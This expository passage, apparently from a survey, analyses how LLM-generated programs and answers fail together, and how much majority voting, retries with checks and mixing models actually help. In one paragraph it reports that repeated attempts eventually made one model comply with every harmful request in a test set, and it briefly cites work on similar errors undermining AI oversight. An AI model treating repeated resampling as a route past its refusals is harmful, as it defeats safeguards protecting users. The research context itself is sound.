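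## Failure overlap among twelve models on 224 programming problems

The coding-agent experiment used one specification, and each combination of agent, model and language wrote the program only once. The following month, *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reported results for 224 problems, with five programs for every combination of model, programming language and prompt. This made it possible to compare how much each of these choices affects whether programs fail together.

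### The problems and the programs

The problems come from PROBE, a collection of 1,651 programming-contest problems that includes 150 programs per problem written by six language models. Nogueira and colleagues used these programs to judge how hard each problem was. They dropped 824 problems as too hard, because fewer than half of the programs passed a third of the tests, and 342 as too easy, because more than half passed at least 95 percent. They also dropped 255 problems whose reference solutions averaged fewer than 50 lines and six that allowed more than one correct output.

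They then built new tests for the remaining 224 problems. One AI agent wrote scripts that generated inputs, another checked that the inputs met each problem's constraints, and the correct outputs came from human-written solutions. Each problem has ten ordinary tests and an average of 20.6 edge-case tests, which use boundary values such as the largest permitted input.

The twelve models include four small commercial ones (GPT-4.1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 4.5 Haiku) and open models ranging from Qwen2.5-Coder (7 billion parameters) to GPT-OSS (120 billion) and DeepSeek-v3.2. Each wrote programs in Python, C++, Java, C and Rust. One prompt asked only for a solution, another told the model to reason step by step first, and a third asked for an unconventional solution. Five samples for each combination of model, language and prompt make 900 programs per problem and about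 200,000 in all.

As in the 1986 experiment, each program had to pass an admission test, which here consisted of three basic inputs. This removed 40.8 percent of the programs. Another 40.2 percent passed every test, and the remaining 19.0 percent passed the basic inputs but failed at least one other test. GPT-OSS wrote fully correct programs 80 percent of the time, while the weakest models did so less than 30 percent of the time. Repeating the analysis with looser and stricter admission rules changed how many programs were admitted but not the main conclusions.

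### Scoring the overlap between two programs

Suppose one program fails Fi of T tests and another fails Fj. If each program's failures fell on the tests at random, the two would share FiFj/T failures on average. With ten tests, a program that fails four and one that fails five would share two. The number varies by chance, with a standard deviation of

√(FiFj(T − Fi)(T − Fj) / (T²(T − 1))),

which is 0.82 in this example. The overlap score is the actual number of shared failures minus the expected number, divided by this standard deviation. If the second program fails all four of the tests that the first one fails, the score is (4 − 2)/0.82, or about 2.4. Random placement would produce so large an overlap only once in 42 cases. Two shared failures would give a score of 0, and none would give −2.4. Because the formula takes each program's number of failures as given, two bad programs don't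 get a high score just for failing often.

On the ordinary tests, the average score was 2.04, and 65.9 percent of pairs overlapped significantly more than expected by chance. On the edge cases, the average score was 3.39, and 71.8 percent of pairs had significant excess overlap.

The rise is smaller than it looks because the maximum score increases with the number of tests, T. Two programs that fail exactly the same tests score √(T − 1), however many tests they fail, so the maximum is 3 for ten tests and about 4.4 for 20.6. Dividing a score by its maximum gives the pairwise correlation between the two programs' failures, which is about 0.68 on the ordinary tests, if all ten count, and very roughly 0.77 on the edge cases. Having more tests also makes it easier for a pair to reach statistical significance.

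The formula also treats all tests as equally hard. Suppose that no program ever fails five of the ten tests, and that two programs each fail four of the other five, chosen at random. They share 3.2 failures on average, twice the 1.6 that the formula gives, so their average score is 2.0. This is almost the measured average, although nothing connects the two programs except that some tests are harder than others. Eckhardt and Lee described this effect with the difficulty function, and scoring ordinary and edge cases separately removes only part of it. The score therefore shows that programs fail together, which is what matters for voting, but not that the models have the same weaknesses. Comparisons between groups of programs are more informative, because all the groups run on the same tests.

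### How much of the possible gain voting delivered

Nogueira and colleagues count a program as correct only if it passes every test for its problem, and define reliability as the proportion of correct programs, averaged over the problems. The earlier experiments measured failure rates per input instead. Reliability was 0.88 for a single program. With a majority vote on each test, it was 0.90 for three programs and 0.91 for five, so three programs removed about a sixth of the failures and five removed about a quarter.

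The figure of 0.88 is hard to reconcile with the admission results, in which 68 percent of admitted programs (40.2 of every 59.2) were fully correct. Averaging over problems instead of programs may account for some of the difference, but the study does not explain it.

A gain of 0.02 could be small because the programs fail together or because there was little left to gain. To distinguish these cases, the study calculates redundancy effectiveness, which is the gain from voting divided by the gain that independent failures would have allowed.

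In an example with three programs and ten tests, programs A and B fail one test each and C fails none, so a third of the programs are correct. The calculation for independent failures spreads each program's failures evenly over the tests, so A and B each fail any given test with probability 0.1, and both fail it with probability 0.01. The majority then passes all ten tests with probability 0.99¹⁰, or 0.904, so the expected gain from voting under this calculation is 0.904 − 0.333 = 0.571.

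If A and B fail different tests, the vote is right every time and raises reliability by 0.667. If they fail the same test, the vote is wrong and reliability drops by 0.333. Since one group can only succeed or fail, the study adds up the actual gains over many groups and divides by the sum of the possible gains. With one group of each kind, the effectiveness is 0.333/1.142, or 0.29. If A and B failed the same test in only one group out of ten, as they would by chance, it would be 0.99.

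The measured effectiveness, which is the proportion of the possible gain that voting achieved, was 0.43 for three programs and only slightly higher, at 0.44, for five. Like the overlap score, it assumes that all tests are equally hard, so even versions written without any contact could score below 1.

### Changing the model, the language or the prompt

Mixing models improved effectiveness more than mixing languages or prompts. The next table compares groups of versions that share one model, language or prompt with groups that mix at least two.

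| What the versions share or mix | Three, shared | Three, mixed | Five, shared | Five, mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0.27 | 0.44 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Language | 0.37 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.44 |
| Prompt | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.44 |

All twelve models did better in groups of three with other models than with more samples of their own. Some mixed groups have two programs from one model, which can outvote the third, so groups of three different models might do better than 0.44.

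The overlap scores also depended more on the model than on the prompt. On the ordinary tests, the overlap score averaged 0.36 higher for programs from the same model than for programs from different models, while sharing a prompt made a difference of only 0.03. On the edge cases, the difference between same-model and different-model programs grew to 0.78, and to 1.47 for GPT-OSS. Strong models fail in ways that other models don't, but samples from the same strong model still fail together. Asking for an unconventional solution achieved little and produced slightly fewer correct programs than the plain prompt, 37.8 percent compared with 40.0 percent.

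Code similarity is a poor guide to whether two programs fail together. The study measured similarity with CodeBLEU, a score that combines matching text, syntax and data flow. Python programs resembled each other least, averaging 0.41 compared with 0.58 for C++, but pairs of Python programs had the most overlap in their failures, with a score of 2.34.

Single-model groups were more reliable than mixed ones, at 0.92 compared with 0.90 for three versions and 0.94 compared with 0.91 for five. This is because more programs from strong models pass the admission test, so strong models supply more of the single-model groups. A model with 60 admitted programs for a problem can supply 34,220 groups of three, while one with 30 can supply 4,060.

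The choice of models matters more than the decision to mix them. GPT-OSS and Gemini 2.0 Flash had the lowest overlap score of any pair, 0.80, and groups drawn from these two reached an effectiveness of 0.59 with three versions and 0.69 with five. Groups of five drawn from Ministral-3 and the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder had negative effectiveness, meaning that voting made them less reliable. No combination beat GPT-OSS alone, which reached a reliability of 0.98, while the most reliable pair, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-OSS, reached 0.97. Voting would have helped only a developer who didn't know which model was best, and then only a little, as with the coding agents.

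Models can still have complementary strengths that voting does not exploit. In *Wisdom and Delusion of LLM Ensembles for Code Generation and Repair*, Vallecillos-Ruiz, Hort and Moonen (2025) gave ten small open models 525 faulty Java functions to repair, with ten attempts each. The best model repaired 112 functions, but at least one model repaired 205, or 83 percent more. Using these extra repairs requires finding a working one among a hundred candidates for each function. Testing only the ten candidates whose code was most similar to the rest found a working repair for 25 functions, because the models often produced similar wrong code. Testing ten candidates that differed as much as possible found one for 164. A test that recognises correct answers can find one that only a single model produced, which a majority vote would discard.

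The evidence on programming languages is less consistent. Almeida, Gashi and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement*, tested programs by 14 models for three old contest problems, using pairs that fail only if both programs fail. They removed the least reliable programs until the average failure rate was 5 in 100,000. On the simplest problem, a C++ program paired with a Java program then failed 44,378 times less often than a single program, compared with 4,790 times for pairs from the whole pool. Independent pairs would have failed 20,000 times less often, so the C++ and Java pairs did better than independence, which Littlewood and Miller's model allows.

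But the result depends heavily on the problem. On another problem, at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, pairing C++ and Java programs improved reliability by a factor of 349, while independent failures would give a factor of 10,000. Almeida and colleagues warn that a single type of fault often dominates once only very reliable programs remain, which can inflate the gains. Their study shows that changing the language can reduce shared failures for some problems and language pairs. For majority voting, the smaller improvement from 0.37 to 0.44 over 224 problems is the better guide.

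They also varied the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is, which Nogueira's group had kept fixed. Higher temperatures made failures overlap less on two of the three problems but reduced the number of usable programs, from 3,723 to 1,964 on one of them.

### Different failures with one cause

Two programs may fail on different tests because of the same mistake, as the 1986 programs that compared cosines did. To find out how common this was, Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 partly correct programs for 15 problems. They chose the problems with the highest and lowest overlap scores, scored separately on ordinary and edge cases, and added three with scores in between.

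One low-overlap problem requires a program to use the arrangement of values on a grid to work out which ones are connected. The 34 partly correct programs failed in 16 different patterns, but most relied on overall quantities such as the grid's dimensions, so they could not distinguish two grids of the same size with different layouts. Eleven of the 34 came from the smallest Qwen2.5-Coder and six from DeepSeek-Coder-v2.

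The common cause was easier to see where the overlap was high. In one problem, many programs carried out K steps one by one instead of calculating the answer directly, and ran out of time on the same large inputs. Four models wrote 209 of the 254 programs with this fault, and the strongest models wrote none. In another problem, programs crashed because they reserved too much memory for local data.

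A majority vote can still give the right output when programs share a weakness, as long as they fail on different tests, so this finding does not reduce the gains already measured. But it makes those gains less certain to hold on inputs outside the test set, which may expose the weakness in all the programs at once. The 15 problems were mostly extreme cases, so they don't show how often different failure patterns have a common cause across all 224 problems.

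### Limits of the evidence

The study left out the largest frontier models, partly because of their cost. Newer models may not fail more independently, even though the stronger of the twelve overlapped less with the others. The programs in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* came mostly from newer models, and many of those programs still failed on identical inputs. The twelve models wrote their programs without running them. A coding agent that tested its program on large inputs might have noticed that it was too slow.

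Nogueira and colleagues regard contest problems as a best case for independence, because they are short, precisely specified and have one correct behaviour. Real specifications add ambiguities that can mislead several versions at once, as they did in the NASA experiment. However, a contest problem may depend on one difficulty that an obvious approach misses, which would make programs more likely to fail in the same way. In the talk *Revisiting Software Diversity with LLMs*, Campos (2026), one of the study's authors, lists more realistic problems among the next steps.

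The problems date from 2021 or earlier, so some models' training data may have included solutions. The authors doubt that this explains the overlap, because the strongest models, which should have memorized the most, had the least correlated failures.

The problems were chosen for medium difficulty, and the average gain from voting over all 1,651 problems could well be smaller than the 0.02 or 0.03 measured here, because voting has little to correct on easy problems and most versions are wrong on very hard ones. The reliability figures also depend on the mix of tests, about two thirds of which are edge cases. Such inputs might be rare in actual use, and a program that fails only on them would then be much more reliable than its score suggests.

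## Retries and majority votes with a single language model

Nogueira and colleagues found that three programs from one model captured only about a quarter of the gain that independent failures would have allowed. However, repeated samples do fail independently on any given question, because each run starts from the same prompt and uses its own random numbers. Eckhardt and Lee had to assume this independence for programming teams, but with a language model it follows from how the sampling works. The difficulty θ of a question is here the probability that this model, with this prompt and these settings, gets it wrong. As with programs, failures correlate over a whole set of questions because θ varies from one question to another.

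Fortuna and Bertalanič checked this account on 13 open models with 3 to 20 billion parameters. They estimated how often each model gave each answer to each question, and used those estimates to predict the accuracy of votes among up to 30 samples. Across 650 combinations of model, benchmark and number of samples, the prediction differed from the measured accuracy by 0.48 percentage points on average.

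### A hundred questions

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with two possible answers. Its probability of error is 0.1 on 70 of the questions, 0.4 on 20 and 0.9 on 10. The table gives the probability of getting the right answer by majority vote and by retrying until a perfect check accepts an answer.

| Questions | θ | One sample | Vote of five | Unlimited votes | Up to five tries with a perfect check |
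|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | 0.1 | 90% | 99.1% | 100% | over 99.9% |
| 20 | 0.4 | 60% | 68.3% | 100% | 99.0% |
| 10 | 0.9 | 10% | 0.9% | 0% | 41.0% |
| All 100 | | 76% | 83.1% | 90% | 93.9% |

If the model failed on every question with the average probability of 0.24, a majority vote of five samples would score 90.7 percent. Because the failure probability varies between questions, the actual vote only approaches 90 percent as the number of samples grows without limit. Compared with a single sample, unlimited voting gains 15 questions from the first two groups, where the model is usually right, and loses one from the last, where each sample is right one time in ten.

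Retrying with a check fails only if every attempt fails, which has probability θ^k after k attempts. Averaged over the questions, the remaining failure rate is E[θ^k]. For the hundred questions it is 6.1 percent after five attempts, 1.2 percent after twenty and 0.05 percent after fifty. Retrying can eventually solve any question that the model sometimes gets right, whereas voting solves only those it usually gets right. (With just two possible answers, one rejection would already reveal the right one, so the last column describes tasks such as programming, where there are many ways to be wrong.)

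### When the wrong answers differ

With more than two possible answers, a plurality vote can succeed even if θ is above one half, because a very large vote almost always picks the model's most common answer. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 30 percent of the time and gives each of seven wrong answers 10 percent of the time. Three samples contain the right answer at least twice with probability 0.216. With probability 0.378 they contain it once, along with two different wrong answers, and a random tie-break then picks it a third of the time. The vote of three is therefore right 34.2 percent of the time, slightly more often than one sample, and a very large vote is almost always right. If all the wrong samples gave the same answer, the vote of three would be right only 21.6 percent of the time, and a very large vote would almost never be right.

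Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, prompted a model to write out its reasoning, sampled several solutions, and took the most common final answer. They argued that mistaken lines of reasoning are less likely than correct ones to arrive at the same answer. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems, Google's PaLM-540B scored 56.5 percent with one solution and 74.4 percent with the most common answer from 40, according to the survey *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

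### Retrying with a check

*Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) measured how many problems a model can solve by retrying when correct answers can be recognised. One of its tasks was SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from Python projects, where a solution counts as correct if the project's own tests pass. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct, running in a coding agent, solved 15.9 percent of the issues with one attempt each and 56 percent with 250. The best single-attempt system at the time solved 43 percent. Five attempts per issue with the DeepSeek model cost $10.80 in total and solved 29.6 percent, while one attempt per issue with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the same agent cost $51 and solved 26.7 percent.

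But if all the issues had been equally hard, 25 attempts would have solved 98.7 percent of them. Some problems are too hard for a model to solve however many times it tries. Brown and colleagues tested Pythia, a family of small models, on a set of programming contest problems, and none of the models solved a single problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each.

The check also has to be reliable. Brown and colleagues found that for 11.3 percent of the SWE-bench Lite issues, the tests could give different verdicts on the same code, so a wrong program may pass by chance. Retrying makes this worse on hard problems, because the model produces more wrong programs that the tests might accept. Suppose a test accepts every correct program and 5 percent of wrong ones. If the model is right 90 percent of the time, 99.4 percent of accepted programs are correct, but if it is right 1 percent of the time,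 only about 17 percent are.

### Why many attempts follow a power law

On any one problem, the failure rate after k attempts is θ^k, so it shrinks by a factor of θ with each attempt. But Brown and colleagues found that the failure rate over a whole benchmark fell far more slowly, roughly as a power of the number of attempts. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, attribute the difference to the variation in difficulty among problems.

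Let θ be the probability that a single attempt at a problem fails. If all values of θ between 0 and 1 are equally common on a benchmark, the average of θ^k, the failure rate after k attempts, is 1/(k + 1). Nine attempts therefore leave 10 percent of problems unsolved, and 99 attempts leave 1 percent. On a problem with θ = 0.5, nine attempts reduce the failure rate to 0.2 percent. Retries quickly solve the easy problems, and the remaining failures come from a shrinking group of problems that the model almost never solves.

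Schaeffer and colleagues prove a more general result. Let s = 1 − θ be the probability that one attempt succeeds. If the density of problems near s = 0 is proportional to s^(b−1), the failure rate after k attempts is proportional to k^(−b) for large k. Under mild conditions, the converse also holds. A benchmark with evenly spread success rates has b = 1. A smaller b means more problems have tiny success rates, so the failure rate falls more slowly.

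Schaeffer and colleagues confirmed that the failure rate falls exponentially with repeated attempts on an individual problem, while the average across problems follows a power law. They used the Pythia models' attempts at 128 maths problems and repeated attempts to make commercial models comply with 159 harmful requests. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Every harmful request eventually succeeded against it, so there was no group of nearly impossible cases, and its average failure rate fell faster than any power law. They also suspect that power laws are common partly because people design benchmarks with a spread of difficulty, so a set of everyday tasks may behave differently.

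The exponent b determines whether more attempts are worthwhile. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reanalyses the 250 attempts per issue on SWE-bench Lite and estimates b at 0.12, compared with 0.34 for a small Llama model on HumanEval, a set of short programming exercises. Halving the failure rate takes about eight times as many attempts when b is 0.34 and about 320 times as many when it is 0.12.

### Voting without a check

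Brown and colleagues had no automatic check for maths word problems, so they compared practical ways of choosing an answer with a perfect selector, which succeeds whenever at least one sample is right. On 128 competition problems, the perfect selector's success rate with Llama-3-8B-Instruct rose from 82.9 percent with 100 samples to 98.4 percent with 10,000. The best of three practical methods, majority voting and two that use a model to score answers, improved only from 40.5 to 41.4 percent. Extra samples find right answers that the model rarely gives, and majority voting doesn't choose these because it picks the most common answer.

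Fortuna and Bertalanič found the same gap in 2026 on five benchmarks. The figures are averages over their 13 models.

| Benchmark | One sample right | At least one of 30 samples right | Change in voting accuracy from 2 to 30 samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school maths) | 34.3% | 54.4% | +0.3 points |
| GSM-Hard (same, with larger numbers) | 18.0% | 28.9% | +1.0 |
| MATH-500 (competition maths) | 29.7% | 47.1% | +1.3 |
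| MMLU-Hard (general knowledge) | 52.4% | 67.7% | +0.8 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 83.1% | 88.4% | +0.8 |

These gains are much smaller than the 17.9 points that Wang and colleagues obtained on GSM8K, and the prompts explain much of the difference. Fortuna and Bertalanič told the models to give the answer first and a short explanation afterwards, so most models answered without working the problem out. Two models reasoned first anyway, and a vote of 30 improved them by 7.2 and 2.8 points. The others changed by between −1.0 and +1.0. Raising the temperature of one model, Qwen2.5-7B, made a right answer more likely to appear among the 30 samples but did not improve the vote, because the additional samples spread over wrong answers.

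To isolate the effect of reasoning, *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without reasoning first, using the same weights. Each model answered 1,171 questions from five benchmarks eight times in each mode. Althoubi then measured how often two wrong answers to the same question matched. For example, if five of the eight answers are wrong, with three giving one answer and two giving another, 8 of the 20 ordered pairs of wrong answers match, a rate of 0.4.

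| Benchmark (8-billion-parameter model) | Wrong answers match, with reasoning | Wrong answers match, without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (competition maths, open answers) | 0.263 | 0.141 |
| MATH-500 (open answers) | 0.509 | 0.379 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.748 | 0.601 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science, four options) | 0.771 | 0.650 |

Reasoning made wrong answers match more often in all ten comparisons, across five benchmarks and two model sizes. Because the reasoning mode makes fewer mistakes, the two modes' wrong answers come from different sets of questions. The pattern still held in all nine comparisons restricted to questions that both modes got wrong at least twice.

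This should make voting less useful, but reasoning also reduced the share of questions on which fewer than half of the samples were right from 36.9 to 13.6 percent. The two effects roughly cancel. When Althoubi compared four reasoning models with four others, a vote of eight samples removed a quarter of the failures on MATH-500 in both groups. On the other four benchmarks, it removed 16 percent for the reasoning models and 9 percent for the others. Weighting the votes by signs of the model's confidence was not significantly better than a plain vote in any of 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark. The weighted vote chose a different answer in only 1.5 percent of cases, and was right in 56.3 percent of those.

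Voting can also make a model worse on many individual questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) counts a question as a backfire if a vote of 64 samples is less likely to be right than one sample. Althoubi reports that this happened on 56.6 percent of GPQA-Diamond questions, which are hard for small models, for one model and 65.7 percent for another. The count treats small and large losses alike, so a question that the model answers correctly 2 percent of the time counts as a backfire even though voting can lower that chance by at most 2 percentage points. The hundred-question example has ten backfires, but voting still gains 14 questions overall.

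A near-unanimous vote can also be wrong. Althoubi cites measurements by Ding (2026) in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48 percent of the GPQA-Diamond questions where more than 80 percent of its samples agreed. The exact percentage is uncertain because the data came from students' runs with no record of the model version.

### Are sampling errors mostly idiosyncratic?

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Beyond Exponential Decay*. They argue that a language model's success depends on a few critical choices in its output, and that when it gets one wrong, it usually does so differently in each sample. If so, samples fail almost independently and voting should correct most errors. They cite the 17.9-point improvement on GSM8K and an 11-point improvement on SVAMP, another set of word problems, as signs that the correlation ρ between samples' errors is closer to 0 than to 1.

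If voting improves accuracy, ρ is below 1, but not necessarily near 0. For independent errors, Arbuzov and colleagues' formula gives a failure rate of e^m, where e is the error rate of one sample and m is the number of samples. This is the probability that all m samples fail, so it applies to retrying with a perfect check, not to voting. But a vote among 40 independent samples would also hardly ever fail if each sample were right 56.5 percent of the time and the wrong answers were scattered. The actual vote was wrong on 25.6 percent of the problems, so its error rate was still nearly 60 percent of a single sample's.

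Direct measurements also contradict the claim that ρ is small. Fortuna and Bertalanič found correlations between 0.53 and 0.97 for their models and tasks, averaging 0.78. The average was still 0.66 for the two models that reasoned before answering, which come closest to Wang and colleagues' setting.

Wrong answers can be scattered even when ρ is high, but Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers match. If wrong answers to a four-option question were spread evenly over the three wrong options, two of them would match a third of the time. The measured rates on GPQA-Diamond are 0.771 and 0.650. For ten options, an even spread would give 0.11, and the measured rates are 0.748 and 0.601. Wrong answers are more scattered on open-ended maths such as AIME, where most pairs differ, so a plurality vote can sometimes pick the right answer even when the model gives it less than half the time.

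Arbuzov and colleagues concede part of this, saying that gaps in a model's knowledge produce the same error in every sample and that they cannot tell in advance which questions will be affected. Their paper combines earlier results and reports no new measurements.

### Attempts that see the previous one

The formula θ^k assumes that the attempts are independent. But people often show the model its earlier answer and ask it to try again. The second answer then depends on the first, and the model can change a correct answer to a wrong one as well as fix a mistake.

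If 76 percent of a model's first answers are right, and revision corrects 15 percent of the wrong ones and spoils 5 percent of the right ones, accuracy falls slightly, from 0.76 to 0.76 × 0.95 + 0.24 × 0.15 = 0.758. The model is three times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but it starts with more than three times as many right answers as wrong ones. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) therefore counts corrected answers (rescues) and spoiled answers (regressions) separately when further reasoning replaces a majority answer. Two methods with the same gain in accuracy can differ in how many right answers they spoil.

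Fortuna and Bertalanič had groups of samples revise their answers twice after reading their own and each other's responses. With five samples, voting accuracy on GSM8K rose from 34.1 to 61.9 percent. The number of other answers hardly mattered, since the gain was 26.5 points with one to read and 26.6 with 29. Much of the improvement probably came from the chance to reason, which the answer-first prompt had not allowed. A single model given five times as much space for its answer improved by 12.4 points without reading any others. The experiment does not show how much the other answers contributed, because it had no condition in which a model revised only its own answer.

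Groups of 30 samples scored about one point lower than groups of five on GSM8K. Fortuna and Bertalanič think that a wrong intermediate result shared by several samples can make the others more likely to reach it. Fresh samples cannot influence each other in this way. But when a test failure shows what is wrong with a program, a retry that sees the failure has information that a fresh attempt lacks. Brown and colleagues kept all attempts separate and suggest giving retries this feedback as an improvement.

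### A million steps in a row

Correlated failures matter more when a task consists of many steps and one uncorrected error ruins it. If 0.1 percent of steps go wrong on average, voting can remove nearly all the errors when every step has the same risk, but none of them when the model always fails on one step in a thousand and never on the others.

| Steps in the task | Single samples | Voting, same risk on every step | Voting, 0.1% of steps always fail |
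|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 90.5% | over 99.99% | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% | over 99.99% | 36.8% |
| 1,000,000 | about 0 | 99.9% | about 0 |

The third column uses the voting rule from Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*. Their system keeps sampling until one answer is k votes ahead of every other. If the right answer has probability p and competes with a single wrong one, it wins with probability

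1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k).

For p = 0.999 and a required lead of k = 3 votes, the vote fails about once in a billion steps. With a lead of two votes, it would fail about once in a million, which gives a 37 percent chance of completing a million steps without an error. The required k grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, but the right answer must be the most likely one on every step. If there is only one possible wrong answer, this means p must be above one half.

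Meyerson and colleagues applied this to the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between three pegs without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes 1,048,575 moves. A separate call to GPT-4.1-mini, a small model without a reasoning mode, handled each move. It received the current position, the previous move and a complete strategy, and had to return the next move and the resulting position. With k = 3, the system made every move correctly.

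Before counting votes, the system also discarded any response that was longer than 750 tokens (pieces of text) or in the wrong format, and drew another. Error rates were around one in a thousand for short responses but about one in ten beyond roughly 700 tokens, where the model tended to argue in circles. Long responses were rare, so discarding them hardly changed the average error rate, but it did reduce shared failures. If all steps had been equally hard, the first two votes would both have been wrong on at most one or two of the million steps. This happened much more often when the system accepted long responses and repaired bad formatting, and less often when it discarded such responses.

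Before the full run, the model attempted the same 10,000 steps twice and got no step wrong both times. Meyerson and colleagues took this as a sign that errors were sufficiently uncorrelated. But if the model always failed on 0.03 percent of steps, a sample of 10,000 would include none of them about one time in twenty, and the full task would contain about 300. The completed run is much stronger evidence that this puzzle had no such steps.

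Step 10,241 came close, needing 18 votes, far more than any other step. In the published wrong answers, the model read the wrong end of a list and took disk 14 to be on top of a peg where the top disk was disk 2. This misreading led two samples to make the same illegal move, but they wrote down different resulting positions. The vote compared the move and the position together, so it counted them as different answers. If the positions had also matched, both votes would have gone to the same wrong answer, making it harder for the right answer to win.

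Meyerson and colleagues warn that a single step with an abnormally high error rate can make a long task fail, and that the error rates of their own steps were unusually uniform. They suggest rewording the prompt between samples so that one bad phrasing doesn't affect every vote. This would make θ an average over several wordings, which would help on steps where the wording causes the errors but not on steps the model cannot do.

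## Different language models that give the same wrong answer

Repeated samples from one model share that model's systematic errors. Another model may make different errors, so a vote among several models could correct errors that more samples from one model would not. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) tested how different the errors are by comparing the answers that hundreds of models gave to the same multiple-choice questions.

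They took the answers from two public leaderboards. On Stanford's HELM, 71 models answered 14,042 general-knowledge questions with four options each. On the leaderboard run by Hugging Face, a platform where developers publish models, 349 models answered 12,032 harder questions, most with ten options.

### How often two wrong models agree

For each pair of models, Kim and colleagues measured how often the two gave the same wrong answer on questions that both got wrong. On HELM, the pairs matched 60 percent of the time on average, compared with a third of the time if both models chose at random among the three wrong options. On the Hugging Face questions, the average was 42.3 percent, compared with 12.7 percent for random choice. Every pair on Hugging Face and 97.5 percent of the pairs on HELM matched more often than the random rate.

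Some matches have an obvious explanation, such as one Llama model being built on another, but others don't. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22 percent of the HELM questions, and gave the same wrong answer on 99.87 percent of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between the two models.

They then ran a regression to estimate how much each characteristic of a pair adds to its agreement rate when the others stay fixed. The starting rate is a percentage, and the other figures are in percentage points.

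| | Hugging Face | HELM |
|---|---|---|
| Different companies, average accuracy | 39.8 | 60.2 |
| Same company | +6.6 | +2.2 |
| Same base architecture | +7.6 | no data |
| One model more accurate by one standard deviation | +1.3 or +1.4 | +5.4 or +5.5 |
| Extra if both are | +2.3 | +2.6 |

Two HELM models from different companies, each one standard deviation more accurate than average, should give the same wrong answer to 73.7 percent of the questions they both get wrong. If both are one standard deviation less accurate than average, the figure is 51.9 percent. On Hugging Face, the corresponding figures are 44.8 and 39.4 percent, so accuracy matters much less there, while a common origin matters more.

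### Matching errors and common failures

The agreement rate covers only questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't measure how many such questions there are. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) uses a measure that covers all the questions, called chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA).

For each question, CAPA multiplies the probabilities that the two models assign to each option and adds up the products. The sum is the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random according to its own probabilities. The observed agreement is the average of these sums over all questions. If only the chosen answers are available, CAPA assigns each a probability of 1.

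The expected agreement comes from two imaginary independent models with the same accuracies, a and b, that spread their wrong answers evenly. With n options per question it is

ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(n − 1),

and CAPA is (observed − expected) / (1 − expected). It is 0 for independent models and rises to 1 for models that always give the same answer with certainty.

In two invented pairs of models, all four models are right on 80 percent of a set of four-option questions, so the expected agreement for each pair is 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 0.653.

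| Share of questions | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 72% | 64% |
| Exactly one right | 16% | 32% |
| Both wrong, same answer | 9% | 3% |
| Both wrong, different answers | 3% | 1% |
| Agreement when both are wrong | 75% | 75% |
| CAPA | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The pairs are equally similar by Kim and colleagues' measure. CAPA scores pair 1 higher because its models give the same wrong answer three times as often, which is what matters in a vote. But CAPA also gives 0.42, nearly as high a score as pair 1's, to two models that fail on exactly the same 20 percent of questions and never give the same wrong answer, even though a third model could break the tie in every one of those cases.

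Goel and colleagues applied CAPA to 130 models from the Hugging Face leaderboard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with models from other developers in the same group. On both question sets, the more accurate groups had higher CAPA scores, overall and within individual subjects. This result and the regression both indicate that better models make more similar mistakes, though the two studies share a leaderboard and part of their data.

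### Are the models alike, or are the questions?

Both measures assume that unconnected models would spread their wrong answers evenly. Question writers try to prevent an even spread by including tempting wrong options. If 80 percent of wrong answers to a question go to one option and 10 percent to each of the other two, two unconnected models that are both wrong will match 66 percent of the time (0.64 + 0.01 + 0.01). That is more than the 60 percent measured on HELM. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the problem, and add that more accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to the right one.

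*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) adjusts for wrong options that tempt many models. Tieman and Markou had 38 models answer questions from ten benchmarks, five times each. For every pair of models, they used the other 36 to estimate how often two wrong answers to the same question match. Their measure also depends on how often both models fail on the same question, because it divides the number of shared wrong answers by the number of cases in which at least one model was wrong.

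If two models are each wrong on 20 percent of questions and fail independently, at least one is wrong on 36 percent of questions and both are wrong on 4 percent. Both are therefore wrong in 11.1 percent of the cases where at least one is. If other models' wrong answers match 70 percent of the time, the expected rate of shared wrong answers is 7.8 percent. A measured rate of 20 percent would be 0.13 of the way from that expected rate to the maximum of 100 percent. For the real models, the average excess on this scale was around 0.14, whether the pair's writing was close in meaning or far apart.

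Some excess remains after allowing for tempting options, but the calculation still assumes that each model is equally likely to fail on every question. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, differences in difficulty alone make separate efforts fail together, so these differences must account for part of the 0.14.

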